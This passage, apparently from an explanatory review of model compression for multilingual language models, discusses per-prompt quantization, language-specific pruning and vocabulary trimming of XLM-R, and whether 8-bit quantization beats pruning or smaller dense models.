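Another way to deal with unfamiliar text is to calibrate on each prompt instead of on a fixed text. *TTQ* (Koike-Akino, Liu and Wang, 2026) measures the activations each prompt produces and uses them to round the weights by AWQ's method. On Qwen3-1.7B at 3 bits, AWQ's average perplexity over three English text collections ranged from 28.2 to 30.0, depending on the calibration text. Rounding for each prompt gave 27.3, compared with 24.2 for the dense model.

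At 4 bits the advantage almost disappeared. The method also has to keep the original weights so that it can round them again, which loses much of the memory saving. Koike-Akino and colleagues did not test whether the method helps in other languages.

### Keeping only one language

A developer who needs only one language can remove much more of the model. In *On Multilingual Encoder Language Model Compression for Low-Resource Languages*, Gurgurov, Gregor and colleagues (2025) further trained XLM-R, which has 279 million weights, on Maltese, Slovak or Swahili text. They then halved the number of layers, narrowed the remaining ones and kept only the 40,000 tokens most common in the chosen language. Between steps, they used distillation to repair the damage.

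The table shows scores averaged over four tasks: topics, sentiment, names and parts of speech.

| Version | Maltese | Slovak | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original XLM-R | 67.1 | 93.0 | 83.5 |
| After further training in the language | 81.4 | 92.3 | 85.9 |
| 87% smaller | 76.2 | 90.9 | 82.7 |
| 92% smaller | 65.8 | 89.6 | 81.4 |

Gurgurov and colleagues summarise the loss as 2–10%. That range fits Slovak and Swahili, but at the smallest size, performance on Maltese fell 19%, to below that of the original model. The Maltese score for recognising names dropped from 69.2 to 37.1, although that test has only 100 sentences. Maltese also had the least text for the further training.

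Removing the other languages' tokens caused almost no loss in performance. In the 87% version, it reduced the model from 131 million to 35 million weights with no measurable loss. But the model can no longer read most text in other languages, so it can't learn a new task from English examples. This loss of cross-lingual transfer is deliberate, and the approach works best for languages that have enough text of their own.

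Large models can also be pruned separately for each language. Zhao and colleagues did this with Llama 3 8B for German, Chinese and Thai and reached an average score of 38.9, while other pruning methods reached at most 15.5. However, Li and colleagues found no benefit from pruning XLM-R separately for each language.

### Are 8 bits or a smaller model better?

For saving memory, 8-bit quantization is a better choice than pruning half the weights. Pruning half the weights of an 8-billion-weight model leaves 8 gigabytes of 16-bit numbers, plus a record of their positions. The whole model quantized to 8 bits also takes up about 8 gigabytes. Marchisio and colleagues found that 8-bit quantization changed average scores in languages other than English by less than 1%, whereas pruning Llama 3 8B, even with M-Wanda, left its perplexity 63% above the unpruned model's.

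Quantization also did better than pruning in a comparison on Llama 3.1 8B. *UniComp* (2026) reports that GPTQ, a quantization method, kept 99.9% of the dense model's performance on knowledge tests and 90.1% on multilingual tests, while Wanda, a pruning method, kept 83.7% and 68.2%.

It is also hard to outperform a smaller dense model by pruning a larger one. Choenni and Titov found that Llama models pruned to half their weights did no better than the next smaller dense model, and DRPruning's multilingual test produced a similar result even after retraining.

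Quantization below 8 bits compares better with smaller models. In Marie and Fujita's translation tests from English, the 2-bit GGUF version of Qwen3-8B scored higher than the dense Qwen3-1.7B in all six languages. The two use roughly the same amount of memory, since 1.7 billion weights need 3.4 gigabytes at 16 bits. But rounding the smaller model to 8 bits would halve its size, probably with little loss.

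When an 8-bit model is too large, the simplest alternative to Thomas's correction is to store each weight in 4 bits instead of 3. This makes the model about a third larger, while corrections for eight languages add only about 1% to the number of weights. However, the fourth bit should also reduce the damage in English, and it doesn't require the software to identify the language. Thomas did not test a 4-bit version, so it is unclear whether the corrections are worth using when a 4-bit model would fit.
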